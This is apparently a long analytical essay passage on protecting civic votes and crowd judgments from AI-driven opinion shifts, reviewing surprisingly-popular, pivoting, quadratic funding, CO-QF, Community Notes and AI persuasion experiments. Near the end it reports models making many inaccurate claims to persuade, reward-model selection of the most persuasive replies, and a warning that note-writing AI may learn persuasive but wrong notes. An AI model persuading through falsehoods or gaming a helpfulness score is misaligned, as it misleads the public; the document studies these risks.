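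In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to look for copying without a log or an answer key. In a consultation with many questions, the city would ask an AI model all of them and group them by the model's answer. Within each group, it would check whether two residents' answers match more often on the same question than on two different questions. Residents who simply copy the model mostly fail this test, because the model gave the same answer to every question in the group and any remaining agreement is largely chance. Residents who think for themselves pass if they both respond to something in the question that the model's answer doesn't capture.

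Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real workers' labels after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. In one dataset, people chose between two AI answers. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, the method scored a genuine worker above a cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of four other methods. For labeling hateful comments, the lead was only 85% to 84%. Some genuine workers scored below the average cheater, so weighting votes by the score would be seriously unfair to them.

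The method has three weaknesses for a city. It works much worse if the city samples a different model from the one people used. It also needs far more questions than most consultations ask, since the workers who compared AI answers labeled about 180 items each. And Zhang and colleagues prove that people can sometimes raise their scores by blending their own view with the model's. A resident whom an assistant has partly persuaded does this without intending to cheat.

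The scores also depend on agreement with other people. Someone with unusual values would get a low score because few neighbors answer the questions as she does, and so would someone who reached the model's views entirely by herself.

### Asking people what others will say

People often know which of their beliefs are common. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge to correct a mistaken majority. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

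Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city. A minority know the capital is Harrisburg and expect most people to get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the correct answer is no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People who know both figures but are unsure which answer is correct will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

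Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Participants answered questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most people predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so their predictions gave the method little information. Weighting votes by confidence did not solve the problem, because people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right.

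The artworks show most clearly how the method handles shared information. Everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare, and a majority vote counts that knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 painting was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognized this only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed to classify a painting as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

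Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, developed a related method for averages, called pivoting. Each person gives an estimate and a guess of the average estimate that everyone else will give. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, sets out the model behind it. Everyone sees the same shared signal, s, and each person also has private information that is right on average. If people put a weight v on their private information and θ is the true value, a large crowd's average estimate, f, and average guess about others, g, are

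f = (1 − v)s + vθ

g = (1 − v)s + vf

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives θ = f + (f − g)/v. The city doesn't know v, so the simplest version of pivoting sets v to 1, which gives the estimate 2f − g.

Suppose a garage would attract 300 cars a day, but a faulty survey that every resident has read puts the figure at 200. Residents give equal weight to the survey and to their own observations, so their estimates average f = 250. They guess that other people's estimates will average g = 225, because they know the others have read the survey too. Pivoting gives 2f − g = 275, which halves the error. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes the stronger correction 3f − 2g, which happens to give exactly 300 here.

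Rilling compared the methods on data from several experiments. In the coin tasks, which come from Palley and Soll, people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads after seeing some flips shown to everyone and, in some cases, additional flips. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error).

| Task | Plain average | 2f − g | 3f − 2g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: everyone also sees private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
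| Coins: only some people see private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins: the better-informed people all see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

Pivoting beat the plain average in every row. The improvement was small and not statistically significant in the third row, which is the closest to a town where the better-informed residents all learned what they know from one assistant. Palley and Soll also found that both estimates and guesses drifted toward 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Pivoting therefore helped least for very lopsided coins. It has trouble removing a belief that people already hold and assume everyone else holds too.

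### Questions with no answer to check

On a question of value, the city can still collect logs, compare residents with an AI model or ask for predictions, since none of these methods requires an answer key. But the fact that the city can use these methods is not a reason to trust them.

Prelec and colleagues say that their method can be applied to claims nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different public policy. This is reasonable for questions that have a correct answer, even if nobody will ever learn it, because the argument about Philadelphia depends only on people's evidence. But every item in their tests had a known answer, so support for the wider claim comes from theory. They acknowledge that the method can find only the answer that best fits people's evidence. If an assistant has misled everyone about the evidence, the method will pick the misleading answer.

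The argument does not apply to pure preferences. Suppose 45% of residents want the park and 55% want the garage, but people predicted that only 30% would want the park. The park is surprisingly popular, but building it would overrule a majority only because residents had misjudged their neighbors. Pivoting has the same flaw. If residents rate the congestion charge at 57 on average and guess that others rate it at 50, pivoting gives 64, and nothing in the data justifies moving that far from the plain average.

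### A shift that reaches everyone equally

Two cities could have identical ratings of the charge, person by person, with an average of 57. In the first city, nobody has interfered, and the ratings reflect how much residents want the charge. In the second, an assistant has added seven points to every rating, and the average would otherwise have been 50. Any method that uses only these ratings must give the same result for both cities, so it must be wrong by at least 3.5 points in one of them.

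More people or a cleverer method would not help. The covariance formula assumes that errors average zero, and its weights add up to 1. If the assistant adds c points to every rating xᵢ, then

Σwᵢ(xᵢ + c) = Σwᵢxᵢ + c

whatever the weights are. As noted earlier, the usual estimates of correlation miss a constant shift too.

Predictions about other people solve this problem only if residents know something about the shift. If the assistant raises their own ratings and their guesses about others by the same seven points, the full shift remains after pivoting. If it raises only their own ratings, from 50 to 57, and they still guess 50 for everyone else, pivoting produces the 64 above and doubles the shift. Pivoting would bring the result back to 50 only if residents guessed 64 for their neighbors, so they would have to believe that their neighbors' ratings had moved twice as far as their own.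 Some people think that others are more gullible than they are, but they may also think so in the city where nobody has interfered.

Telling the two cities apart takes an earlier baseline or a group of people whom the influence didn't reach.

### Counting only people who haven't used AI

In the running example, the assistant reached 70% of the 1,000 residents and raised their ratings by 10 points. It didn't affect the other 30%, so counting only their ratings would give the right answer of 50 if the two groups would otherwise have had the same average.

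But people who don't use AI may differ from those who do. Suppose that without AI influence the unexposed residents would average 44 and the rest 52.6. The whole city would still average 50, because 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 52.6 is about 50. The assistant raises the second group's average to 62.6 and the city's to 57. If the city counts only the unexposed, it gets 44, which is six points too low instead of seven too high.

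Counting everyone produces an error of 0.7 times the assistant's effect on the people it reached, while counting only the unexposed produces an error of 0.7 times the true difference between the groups. Counting only the unexposed is therefore better only if that difference is smaller than the assistant's effect. The city sees a gap of 18.6 points between the groups but can't tell from one survey that 10 of them come from the assistant and 8.6 were there already. Giving the unexposed group 68% of the total weight would produce the correct result of 50, but the city would have to know that result already to choose the weight.

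Statisticians can adjust for differences they have measured. If the unexposed residents are older and more likely to own cars, the city can give more weight to the younger ones without cars until the group resembles the whole population. Suppose this removes five points of the 8.6-point difference. The error then falls from six points to about 2.5. Weighting won't remove differences nobody recorded. An important one may be distrust of new technology, which could affect people's views on a charge that uses cameras to read license plates.

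The problem gets worse as AI use spreads. If only 3% of residents avoid AI, a city of 1,000 has 30 people left to count. They are probably unusual in many ways, and even they will have talked to neighbors who use it.

### Hidden AI use and feigned independence

Weighting judgments by AI use gives people a reason to hide that use. Suppose the city counts only residents who say they haven't used an assistant, and 100 committed supporters of the charge falsely say the same. If they all rate the charge at 90, the average of the supposedly unexposed group rises from 44 to 55.5. The rule excludes users who answer honestly and gives more influence to those most willing to lie. It also discourages residents from using an assistant to look up facts they need.

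The city could require logs instead of relying on what people report, but it would then hold a record of what each resident asked and when, with the privacy risks described earlier. The logs could still be incomplete, because someone could use a second account or read an answer on a friend's phone.

To protect some of their privacy, each resident can privately toss a coin, answer truthfully if it lands heads, and say "yes, I used AI" if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about the person who gives it, while everyone who says "no" is unexposed, provided they follow the instructions. In the running example, about 150 people would say "no", and the typical sampling error of their average would be 1.6 points, up from 1.2 for all 300 unexposed residents. This method protects people who admit to using AI, but it doesn't stop others from lying.

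Weights based on patterns of agreement can be gamed in a different way. Members of a campaign can look independent by varying their answers to questions they don't care about, then answer alike on the one that matters. This makes them less accurate if the city checks answers against the facts, but there is no such penalty on questions of value. Someone using AI to run many fake participants could give each one a different set of opinions and have them agree only on the charge.

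Prelec and colleagues warn that people can also manipulate predictions. Suppose 40% of voters support the charge, and honest predictions of its support would average 45%. Support is lower than predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no". If a fifth of voters predict 0% instead, the average prediction falls to 36%, and the answer becomes "yes" even though no votes have changed. Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring people to reward honest answers and accurate predictions. A small reward may work for people labeling images, but it is unlikely to deter a business that would lose customers if the charge went ahead.

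People have much less reason to lie about using AI if their answers don't affect how much their ratings count. The city could count every rating equally and use the answers only to study how far assistants might have moved opinion. This would also avoid the objection that some residents' ratings count for less than others', but any shift would remain in the result until someone decided what to do about it.

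## Discounting votes from people who usually agree

A city could count votes with a pairwise discount, which automatically reduces two participants' joint influence the more often they have supported the same things. The city wouldn't have to estimate whose errors overlap or find out why two people agree and whether they are mistaken. The discount was first developed for grants, and some of the reasons for it don't apply to votes.

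### Quadratic funding

A foundation may want to pay for public goods, such as free software or a neighborhood garden, without knowing which ones people value. If it relies on donations, people give too little, because each donor gets only a small part of the benefit and can enjoy what others pay for. If it holds a vote, a project that matters enormously to a few people can lose to one that most people mildly like. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose a scheme called quadratic funding to avoid both problems. People donate to the projects they like, and the foundation tops up each project's donations, c₁ to cₙ, until the total is

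F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A single donor who gives $100 attracts no subsidy, because squaring the square root of 100 gives 100 again. A hundred donors who give $1 each produce $10,000 (100²), of which $9,900 is subsidy. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software this way, has a fixed pool of money for each round, so it scales the subsidies to fit.

The formula gives a project the right amount of funding when donors are selfish. If donor i gives one more dollar, the project receives (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ more dollars. She stops giving when one more dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars to her. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar spent on the project is worth one dollar to them combined.

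This result assumes that donors care only about their own benefit and act alone. If people also give for their friends' sake, the formula counts some benefits twice and the project gets too much. Two friends can also cheat by each putting $1,000 into a fake project. The formula turns their $2,000 into $4,000, which they split. They could take nearly all of a fixed pool this way, or as much as they liked if the pool weren't fixed.

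### The pairwise discount

Multiplying out the square shows that a project receives its donations plus 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, used this to limit what any pair can extract. Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, multiplies each pair's subsidy by

k = M/(M + T)

T measures how much the two people have backed the same projects. To calculate it, the foundation multiplies their donations to each project, takes the square root, and adds up the results over all projects in the round. The foundation also chooses M, and a lower M makes the discount larger. The table uses M = 10.

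| T | Share of joint subsidy kept | Subsidy without the discount | Subsidy with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | $2 | $1.82 |
| 10 | 50% | $20 | $10 |
| 25 | 29% | $50 | $14.29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $19.80 |

Two people's joint subsidy stays below 2M, or $20 here, however much they donate together, so the two friends with the fake project would gain very little. A group of n people can extract at most n(n − 1)M, which is $900 for ten people but $99,000 for a hundred, so the rule gives little protection against someone who can open many fake accounts. Buterin suggests setting a lower M for accounts that the foundation is less sure belong to real, separate people.

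In the discussion below Buterin's post, Gitcoin's team reported that the official results of its seventh grant round used the pairwise rule. Another participant suggested applying the rule to votes, so that two people would have less influence in the current poll the more their votes had correlated in past polls. The participant argued that a poll yields the most information when each vote is hard to predict.

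That argument would also favor random votes. A resident who tosses a coin casts the least predictable vote possible, but it contains no information about what she wants. A resident with settled values is fairly easy to predict. If she cares about clean air, she will probably support the park, the congestion charge and the new tram line, along with everyone else who cares about clean air.

### What a discounted vote would look like

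The participant gave no formula for votes, but a later paper supplies one. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, treat votes as donations, apply a funding formula and take the square root of the result. Without a discount, 1,000 people with one vote each count as 1,000. They use this step to extend their own funding scheme, but it works equally well with Buterin's. If every pair among n voters keeps a share k of its joint influence, the group counts as

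√(n + n(n − 1)k)

votes. With k = 0.29, 1,000 people count as about 535 and 2,000 people as about 1,070. Their influence still grows in proportion to their numbers, whereas the effective number of judgments in a correlated group levels off at 1/r. A pairwise discount is therefore not a correction for shared error in the statistical sense. It is a penalty whose size depends on the choice of M.

The city would also have to measure agreement differently. Two unrelated donors will rarely pick the same projects out of hundreds, so T stays near zero for them. But two unrelated voters who answer 50 yes-or-no questions will match on about 25 of them by chance. If the city counted every match, that pair would lose 71% of its joint influence. The city would have to count only agreement beyond the level it expected from unrelated people. Researchers who study similarity between AI models disagree about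 how to calculate that expected level.

### Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding

Pairwise discounting compares people two at a time, so it misses some of the ways that groups cooperate. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) found in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that it does not meet their technical definition of resistance to collusion. They proposed a connection-oriented scheme that compares groups instead of individuals.

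The first version of Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding (CO-QF) guaranteed that if a group's members all raised their donations together, the subsidy would grow less than proportionally. In practice, Gitcoin's donors belonged to so many overlapping groups that the scheme discounted nearly every donation, and projects received almost equal amounts. Staff and grant recipients complained that it did not favor the good projects. Miller, Weyl and Kanich then gave up the guarantee and designed a milder version, which calculates a project's subsidy as follows:

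1. Sort donors into groups. Give each donor a weight in every group she belongs to, with her weights adding up to 1.
2. Take two groups and set aside anyone who belongs to both.
3. Within each group, multiply each remaining member's donation to the project by her weight in the group, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the two groups' sums together, take the square root, and add it to the project's subsidy.
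5. Repeat this for every pair of groups, counting each pair in both orders, then scale all the projects' subsidies to fit the pool.

The groups could be a firm's departments or a city's neighborhoods. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to. A donor's weight in each group was the share of her donations that went to that project.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben each give $50 to a playground. Ann also gives $50 to a library, and Ben also gives $50 to a choir. When the scheme compares the library's group with the choir's, Ann's donation to the playground counts as $25 on one side and Ben's as $25 on the other. The square root of 25 × 25 is 25, and counting both orders gives the playground a subsidy of $50 before scaling. Ordinary quadratic funding would give it $100. If Ben had given his second $50 to the library instead, he and Ann would belong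 to exactly the same groups, and the playground's subsidy would be zero.

With groups defined this way, someone who gives only to the playground adds nothing to its subsidy either. All the playground's donors belong to its group, so there is no donor outside that group for her to agree with.

### Results at Gitcoin

Miller and colleagues report that CO-QF reached 89% adoption at Gitcoin and distributed just over $4 million. Their detailed figures show that 32 of 38 funding rounds (84%) used CO-QF or a blend of it with ordinary quadratic funding. Those rounds gave out about $4 million of $4.5 million, so the 89% fits the share of the money better than the share of the rounds. Organizers could choose ordinary quadratic funding instead, so these figures suggest that most of them preferred CO-QF, at least as part of a blend.

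To find out why, Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds and did not work for Gitcoin. Six said that ordinary quadratic funding favored the most popular projects too much. One said that donors had no time to read every description and gave to projects whose names they remembered, so marketing helped. All eight thought CO-QF distributed money better, and five said it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit the community. But four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed a larger subsidy.

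The simulations tested whether CO-QF also produces better outcomes when people care about one another. Each had 25 donors, in five groups of five, who could give to a single public good. Miller and colleagues calculated the donations at which nobody could gain by changing her own, then compared the total benefit, minus the cost, with the best possible. CO-QF came closer to the best possible than ordinary quadratic funding or plain donations at every level of concern for others they tried. It also did well when the groups were a poor guide to whom people cared about. However, the simulated pool was unlimited and no projects competed for it, unlike Gitcoin's.

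This is modest evidence from people with a stake in the result. Miller and Weyl helped design the scheme they were evaluating, Weyl co-invented quadratic funding, and one of the paper's authors worked part-time for Gitcoin during some of the research. The interviewees knew the scheme well, but there were only eight of them, and seven were men. Nobody measured whether the projects that gained money turned out better than those that lost it.

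CO-QF also allocates money rather than combining value judgments. A project that loses its subsidy keeps the donations people gave it, and its supporters can give more. Someone whose value judgment counts for less has no such remedy. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, an earlier workshop paper by Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), presents CO-QF as a framework for public decisions in general, including decisions about AI alignment, but the results from Gitcoin don't show that it would work for those decisions.

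### People who agree for good reasons

One participant in the discussion of *Pairwise coordination subsidies* asked what would happen to people who don't know each other but all care about climate change. If they always back climate proposals, the rule treats them as a coordinated group and reduces their influence.

Buterin replied that the rule starts afresh in each funding period, so the penalty would not build up. It also would not matter whether donors spread $10 across ten climate projects or gave it all to one. He conceded that the rule discriminates against genuinely strong preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does, but he considered this partly a benefit, because close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure or taxes, and so need the subsidy less. Climate projects might gain, because they attract supporters from very different backgrounds.

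This is a good defense for grants, because members of a tennis club can collect dues to repair their own courts, and it makes sense to save the subsidy for people who would find it harder to organize. But it is a poor defense for votes, since residents who agree about the garage have no other votes to make up for the ones the city discounts. Starting over each period wouldn't help these residents either if the city calculated its discounts from past polls, as the voting proposal requires.

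The objection also came up at Gitcoin. One interviewee said that several people might watch projects deliver round after round, independently conclude that the same ones were good, and then lose influence for agreeing. He said this had already happened. Gitcoin's explanation of an earlier version of the scheme gives the opposite example, in which a company instructs its employees to donate to a project that benefits the company. Those donations aren't independent, even though they come from separate people. The donations could look exactly alike in both cases, just as votes alone don't show whether people agree because of shared reasons or shared corruption.

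Miller, Weyl and Erichsen accept that their mathematics can't separate good coordination from bad, so they discount both and favor projects whose supporters have little in common. That policy can be reasonable for a foundation that wants to spread its money widely. But a city using it to learn what its residents value would discount accurate answers along with distorted ones.

### Unequal votes

Discounting votes also gives people an unequal say. Suppose 550 residents of the town want the garage and 450 want the park. The garage's supporters usually vote alike, so each pair keeps 29% of its joint influence. The park's supporters rarely agree on anything else, so each pair keeps 91%. By the formula above, the garage gets about 295 votes and the park about 429. The garage would need the support of about 640 of the 1,000 residents to win.

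Defenders of quadratic methods don't regard equal votes as ideal. Buterin and colleagues argue that one person, one vote follows the will of the majority even when another choice would create more value overall, and that such systems often oppress minorities. In quadratic voting, a related method, people spend "voice credits" on the issues they care about, and casting twice as many votes on an issue takes four times as many credits. If everyone receives the same number of credits, people have unequal influence on an issue only because they choose to spend their credits differently.

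A pairwise discount creates a different kind of inequality. A resident loses influence because of how other people voted, which she can't control, and she may not know how much her vote is worth until the city has counted everyone else's. She could regain some influence by voting against her own views on issues she cares less about. The discount can also hurt the minorities that quadratic methods are meant to help. A religious minority whose members vote alike to protect their schools would lose more influence than a majority that is divided on most other questions.

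This is a serious problem when the people who lose a vote need to see it as legitimate. The garage's 550 supporters could reasonably say that the town took the decision away from them because they had agreed too often. The town could avoid this by using discounts only to choose which proposals reach the ballot, where it makes sense to look for support from varied groups, and then counting the final votes equally.

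### Campaigns that recruit strangers

Both schemes rely on detecting ties between supporters, so they miss a campaign whose supporters have none. A participant in the discussion described two conspirators who never donate to the same project but each persuade innocent strangers to support a fake one. With M = 10, a hundred strangers who each give $1 to the fake project and have no other projects in common would attract a subsidy of about $9,000. A hundred gardening club members who give the same amounts to a real garden, but share enough other projects to bring T to 25, would attract about $2,800.

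Buterin agreed that this was a risk and doubted that any funding scheme could remove it. It seemed impossible to him to tell a public good that benefits many people from one that has only tricked as many people into believing it does. The participant didn't think this was a strong objection to the rule, which at least makes simpler kinds of cheating harder.

Buterin's one suggestion was to wait some years, then refund part of the donors' money depending on how many people by then thought the project had been a good idea. This could work well for a playground that never gets built. It would work less well for changes in values, because people may approve of a change for the same reason they went along with it. Bob, for example, would vote for the refund after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

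An AI assistant that persuades people one at a time would produce the same pattern as the conspirators' campaign. Its users need not know one another or have supported anything together before.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a related rule. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. This is called a bridging method, after the wider idea of bridging systems. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines these as systems that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar fact-checking systems.

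Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model that X uses to score notes. It predicts user u's rating of note n, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate. The product fᵤfₙ is the part of the rating that comes from the user's viewpoint matching or clashing with the note's. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's own helpfulness, and X normally publishes the note if iₙ exceeds 0.40. X computes the values that best fit all the ratings, with a small penalty for large values.

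A simplified example shows the difference from a majority vote. Let μ be 0.5, and let users fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The first camp is 90% of the raters and gives a note 1, while the second gives it 0. The note would have passed under the majority rule that X used until February 2022, which required at least 84% of raters to find a note helpful. In the new model, iₙ = 0 and fₙ = 0.5 fit the ratings perfectly, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The note's viewpoint explains all of its support, so X doesn't publish it. If both camps had given it 1, iₙ would have been 0.5 and the note would have appeared.

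Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared data from before and after the switch, covering 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. Contributors' ratings became less polarized. A score for how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Polarization also fell among people who contributed in both periods, so new arrivals don't fully explain the drop. But the comparison had no control group, and other changes to X could have contributed.

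It is less clear whether the notes improved. Ten evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the later notes averaged 28.8 compared with 15.5 for the earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Fewer notes also received a verdict under the bridging rule than under majority rule. In Selvam and colleagues' data, which run to January 2025, 88% of notes still needed more ratings.

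Many of the notes that fail are probably about the subjects that divide people most. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analyze 1.9 million notes with ideological data on 13 countries and argue that the design causes this. X can leave a disputed post without a note, but the town has to decide what to do with its empty lot. If the town required agreement between usual opponents and they split as usual, the lot would stay empty, which favors the people who want it that way.

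The model also places everyone on a single line. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real ones. Two people at opposite ends of that line may still have the same age, income or favorite AI assistant, yet their agreement would count as diverse. Selvam and colleagues, who include X staff, also found that coordinated accounts can fabricate agreement, and X has deployed countermeasures.

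### When the same influence reaches every group

Bridging works well against an influence that reaches only one side. If an assistant popular with one camp raises that camp's ratings of a note, the model attributes most of the change to viewpoint. The pairwise rule also offers some protection, because people who rely heavily on the same assistant would agree with one another unusually often, which would reduce their joint influence.

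Judging by how they work, neither rule would discount a shift in ratings that an AI caused across the whole population, though nobody seems to have tested this. For example, if both camps would rate a note at 0.6 on average, iₙ is 0.1 and X would not publish it. Suppose an assistant that both camps use praises the note, and both averages rise to 0.95. The camps still don't differ, so the whole increase goes into iₙ, which rises to 0.45, and X publishes the note. The model would produce the same result if the assistant had told everyone something true and important.

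A pairwise discount barely reduces the influence of people who have never voted alike, so it does little the first time an assistant persuades them all to vote the same way. If the assistant goes on persuading everyone, every pair of residents agrees more often, and every pair's discount grows. But when all pairs have the same discount, both sides of a vote lose almost the same proportion of their influence, and the outcome stays the same. As with statistical weights, redistributing influence among residents can't remove a shift that they all share.

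A city using CO-QF could improve on this by instead grouping residents by the AI assistant they use most, with another group for people who use none. A proposal would then need support from several groups to do well, so a slant from one company's assistant would no longer be enough. This would combine bridging with diversity across providers. But residents might lie about which assistant they use, and only the shrinking group of nonusers would provide a real check on a slant that all the assistants share.

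The problem could get worse if developers use cross-group agreement as a training target. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI systems write notes while people continue to rate them. A model would predict how various kinds of users would rate each note, and the AI would be trained to increase the predicted helpfulness score. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that an AI trained this way may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. A note needs broad appeal to score well, so the training would favor notes that persuade people in every camp, whether or not the notes are true.

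## Limiting how far AI systems are trained to persuade

Unlike the defenses described so far, limiting persuasive optimization could make AI systems less able to change people's minds. Persuasive optimization means training, prompting or selecting an AI system for its success in changing what people believe or want. In the running example, an assistant moves 70% of residents by 10 points each, which moves the average by 7. If its developer halved the effect on each person, the average would move by 3.5. This would help even if everyone used the same assistant, when weighting people's judgments and discounting their votes both fail.

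How much such a limit could achieve depends on where an assistant's persuasive power comes from.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

In the largest experiments on this question, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with adults in the United Kingdom. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe the experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the participants' average final rating with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

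The paper reports 76,977 participants across three experiments, but this total counts people once for each experiment they joined. In all, 42,357 different people took part.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained some of the models specifically to persuade. They trained some open models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. For other tests, they trained a second AI system, a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) had already listed this technique as a reason why AI might out-persuade people, and compared it to choosing the most promising speech from a team of speechwriters.

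The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points. An AI system with web search checked the accuracy of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
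| Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3, average of all models | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025) |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The instruction to use facts raised it by 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Model size mattered less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would be 3.2 points more persuasive. That is less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in how OpenAI refined them after the initial training.

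Giving a model information about the person, such as her age, politics and reasons for her view, made it just 0.4 points more persuasive. Much the same arguments work on most people, so a company doesn't need private data to shift a population's views in one direction, and privacy rules would do little to prevent such a shift.

The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. More of its claims were also wrong. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to make things up increased its false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

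Combining the most effective methods moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate. However, the participants were paid volunteers, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI system without being paid.

### AI against expert persuaders

Newer AI systems have since out-persuaded trained people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants chatted by text with either a human persuader or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic.

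The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
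|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before the last test, the coached debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their gain over earlier results was not statistically significant. Of the people who started out against a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

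Its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined, defined by characteristics such as demographics and politics. This breadth is as worrying for aggregation as the size of the effect, because an assistant that moves almost every group in the same direction produces something close to the uniform shift that no reweighting can remove. If an assistant moved only one kind of person, a city could notice by comparing groups.

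AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the cap, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. But the cap removed only 4.2 points of an effect of nearly 14, so the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared debating champion. Few people would wait 90 seconds for 50 words of help with a tax form, so a developer would have to apply the cap only to contested topics.

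In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with neutral conversation, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If the 7-point shift in the running example faded at the same rate, only about one point would remain. A city could therefore protect its vote somewhat by waiting a while after a burst of persuasion. Waiting helps less if residents consult the same assistant every week, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

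### Removing rewards for changed minds

The most direct limit is for developers not to use changes in people's beliefs to train models or choose their replies. For the companies' own models, this would currently achieve little. In the *Science* experiments, the reward model added an average of 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8, so removing it would make these models about 6% less persuasive. The open models would become about 24% less persuasive. Most of the models' persuasiveness comes from abilities that developers want for other reasons, such as knowing many facts and answering objections clearly.

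The limit could matter more in future. Hackenburg and colleagues consider their result a lower bound, because the reward model could choose only among replies that followed one strategy. A company with many millions of conversations could also train a model much more intensively than they did. Ruling out that kind of training is easier before anyone's business depends on it.

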